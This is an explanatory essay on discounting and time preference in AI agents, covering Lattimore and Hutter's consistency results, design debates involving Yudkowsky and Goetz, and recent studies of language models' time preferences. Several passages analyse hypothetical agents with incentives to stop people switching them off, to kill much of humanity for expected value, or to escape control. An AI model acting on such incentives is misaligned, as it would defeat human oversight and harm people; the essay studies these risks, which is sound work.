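The agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down as it ages, but it must not change their ratios. If it gave step 50 twice the weight of step 60 at the start, it must still do so at step 49. Otherwise, for some pair of rewards at steps 50 and 60, it would choose one at the start and the other at step 49.

A fixed lifetime passes this test, because the agent gives full weight to every step before some date and none after it. A constant horizon, in which the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, fails. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop once for a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next, it plans to stop at the next step, where the reward is larger. At each new step it makes the same plan again,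 so it never stops and gets no reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step.

So an agent can wait forever because it is short-sighted as well as because it is patient. The short-sighted agent does better if it can predict its own changes of mind, because it can then treat its later selves as other players, as in Arrow's game between generations. In one solution it stops at the second step for 2/3, and in another it stops at the first step for 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter take this ambiguity as a further reason to build agents with consistent weights. They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses very little.

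Equal weights satisfy the condition on ratios but don't guarantee that a best plan exists. For an agent without discounting, Lattimore and Hutter can guarantee one only if the total reward still to come is expected to shrink towards zero, which rules out the button that gives reward for ever.

### What should designers build in?

A consistent set of weights can still be unsafe. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agent a fixed lifetime and assumes that the agent then retires. The assumption is convenient in a theoretical paper, but Yudkowsky had objected in 2008 to people who wanted to build it into a real machine. He wrote that an artificial intelligence that planned for exactly a thousand years would readily do something that made the galaxy explode in year 1,001.

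One commenter replied that people don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so a machine that satisfies their wishes up to year 1,000 would prevent an explosion soon after. This argument works if people in year 1,000 know what is coming, but not if nobody foresees the disaster or the machine could hide it.

A designer who chooses a horizon that moves forward each year could still end up with a fixed one. Another commenter imagined an agent that gives full weight to the coming year, half weight to the rest of the next century and none to anything later. If it can rewrite its own code, it will want to tie these weights to fixed calendar dates, because its later selves would otherwise spend resources on things it doesn't value now. The agent would then be consistent, but in a hundred years it would have no reason to do anything.

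Yudkowsky's argument against a 5% discount rate came from a conversation with Carl Shulman. If weights fall by 5% a year and the same rule also applies to the past, a benefit a thousand years ago counts for about $2 \times 10^{22}$ times as much as the same benefit today. A machine with these weights has an enormous incentive to look for a way to travel back in time, however poor its chances.

This objection depends on giving weight to the past, but Lattimore and Hutter's agents add up rewards only from the present step on. Removing the discount also does not remove the incentive to time travel. A commenter pointed out that an agent with equal weights would still want to time travel if its resources could grow exponentially, because a thousand more years of growth at 5% would multiply them by more than $10^{21}$. Another commenter thought that such an agent would have an infinite incentive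 to escape from the universe before it runs down.

Their underlying complaint was that equal weights make utility unbounded, so tiny chances of huge rewards can dominate the agent's decisions. Discounting does bound utility if the reward per step is bounded.

Goetz meant his calculation to show that discounting leaves the distant future with almost no value. He later updated *Rationalists don't care about the future* with a warning about not discounting. He wrote that a machine that ignores the distant future may neglect to settle space, but it won't kill 90% of the people on Earth for posing a threat during a dangerous transition.

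On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of $10^{14}$ future people, a machine that simply maximised expected lives would kill 90% of eight billion people, or 7.2 billion, to raise humanity's chance of survival by about 1 in 14,000. At the discount rate Goetz used, about 6.9% a year, almost all the value lies in the next few decades. If the population stayed small for that long, the killing would destroy about nine tenths of the value, so a machine using that rate would do it only if it made survival ten times as likely.

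Discounting protects most people, but not every individual. If everyone would otherwise die at once, the discounting machine would still kill a million people to raise the chance of survival by slightly more than 1 in 8,000. Goetz's example is therefore a better argument for constraints on what a machine may do than for any particular discount rate.

A commenter named Tyler wanted to leave discounting out of a machine's final goals. He argued that agents discount because they can't predict or control the future very well, and that how well they can do this depends on their abilities. A chess computer with a discount built into its goals could never learn to care about moves further ahead, even if more computing power let it foresee them. Without the discount, he thought, it could work out for itself how much attention to give the distant future. Lattimore and Hutter attribute a related idea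 to Shane Legg and Hutter, who thought that the environment itself can make delay risky. Lattimore and Hutter call this idea elegant, but note that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is.

Tyler's proposal has the same advantage as discounting for extinction risk, because the agent's effective discount rate changes with the evidence. It also has the same weakness, because the agent can change the risk. An agent with a 0.1% chance of breaking down at each step would press the button at about step 32, but if it first made itself a hundred times more reliable, it would wait until about step 317. If the main risk to its plans is that people will switch it off, it has a reason to stop them, which a built-in discount weakens but doesn't remove.

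### Time preference in language models

The designers in this debate expected to write down a machine's goals. Developers instead train large language models on text and feedback, so researchers then have to find out what time preferences the models show.

The discount factor used in training doesn't determine whether a model weighs all times equally. A model trained with γ = 1 on one-minute tasks would never have had to compare a reward today with one next year. If someone asked it to, its answer might come from the text it learned from or from the wording of the question.

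Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. The later sum ranged from half as much to 30 times as much, and the delay from one month to 60. For each delay, they estimated the sum $M$ at which a model was indifferent, so that $1{,}000/M$ measures how much a later dollar counts. They then fitted two curves to the results:

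$$\text{exponential: } e^{-kt} \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

The hyperbola closely matched the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, since a hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential over long delays. Hyperbolic discounting also leads agents to abandon their plans. But the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and a curve fitted to five years of delay is weak evidence of how models discount over centuries.

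Studies disagree even about whether models are more patient than people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted money more steeply than humans do, over delays of up to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. On a standard 27-choice questionnaire, the models' discount rates $k$ were three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. At the human rate, $100 in a month is worth about $72 now, compared with $88 to $95 at the models' rates. The two studies used different models and questions, so the results don't show that models in general have become more patient.

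Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models reason sensibly about time. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. In those versions, their main subject, a small model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, such as o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A low discount rate is therefore little evidence that a model reasons sensibly about time, since the model may also ignore deadlines.

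Other experiments found similar instability. Someone with ordinary time preferences becomes more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rises or the delay shrinks, but most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), including several built for step-by-step reasoning, didn't follow this pattern. Prompts also affected choices in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), where future-oriented instructions led DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini to choose later rewards.

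All of these choices are about money, so they can't reveal a model's δ. A model that prefers $1,000 now to $1,040 in a year may only be allowing for interest, or for the chance that nobody will pay. Most of the choices are also answers to one-off questions. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) proposes testing whether models keep waiting, minute by minute, through a long interaction, which would be closer to the problem of the agent with the button.

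Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that developers should control time preference explicitly instead of leaving it to training. They located the parts of Qwen3-4B's network that affect its choices between short-term and long-term answers, and added a signal there while the model was running. At the best setting, the signal multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but a slightly stronger signal made the model's writing worse.
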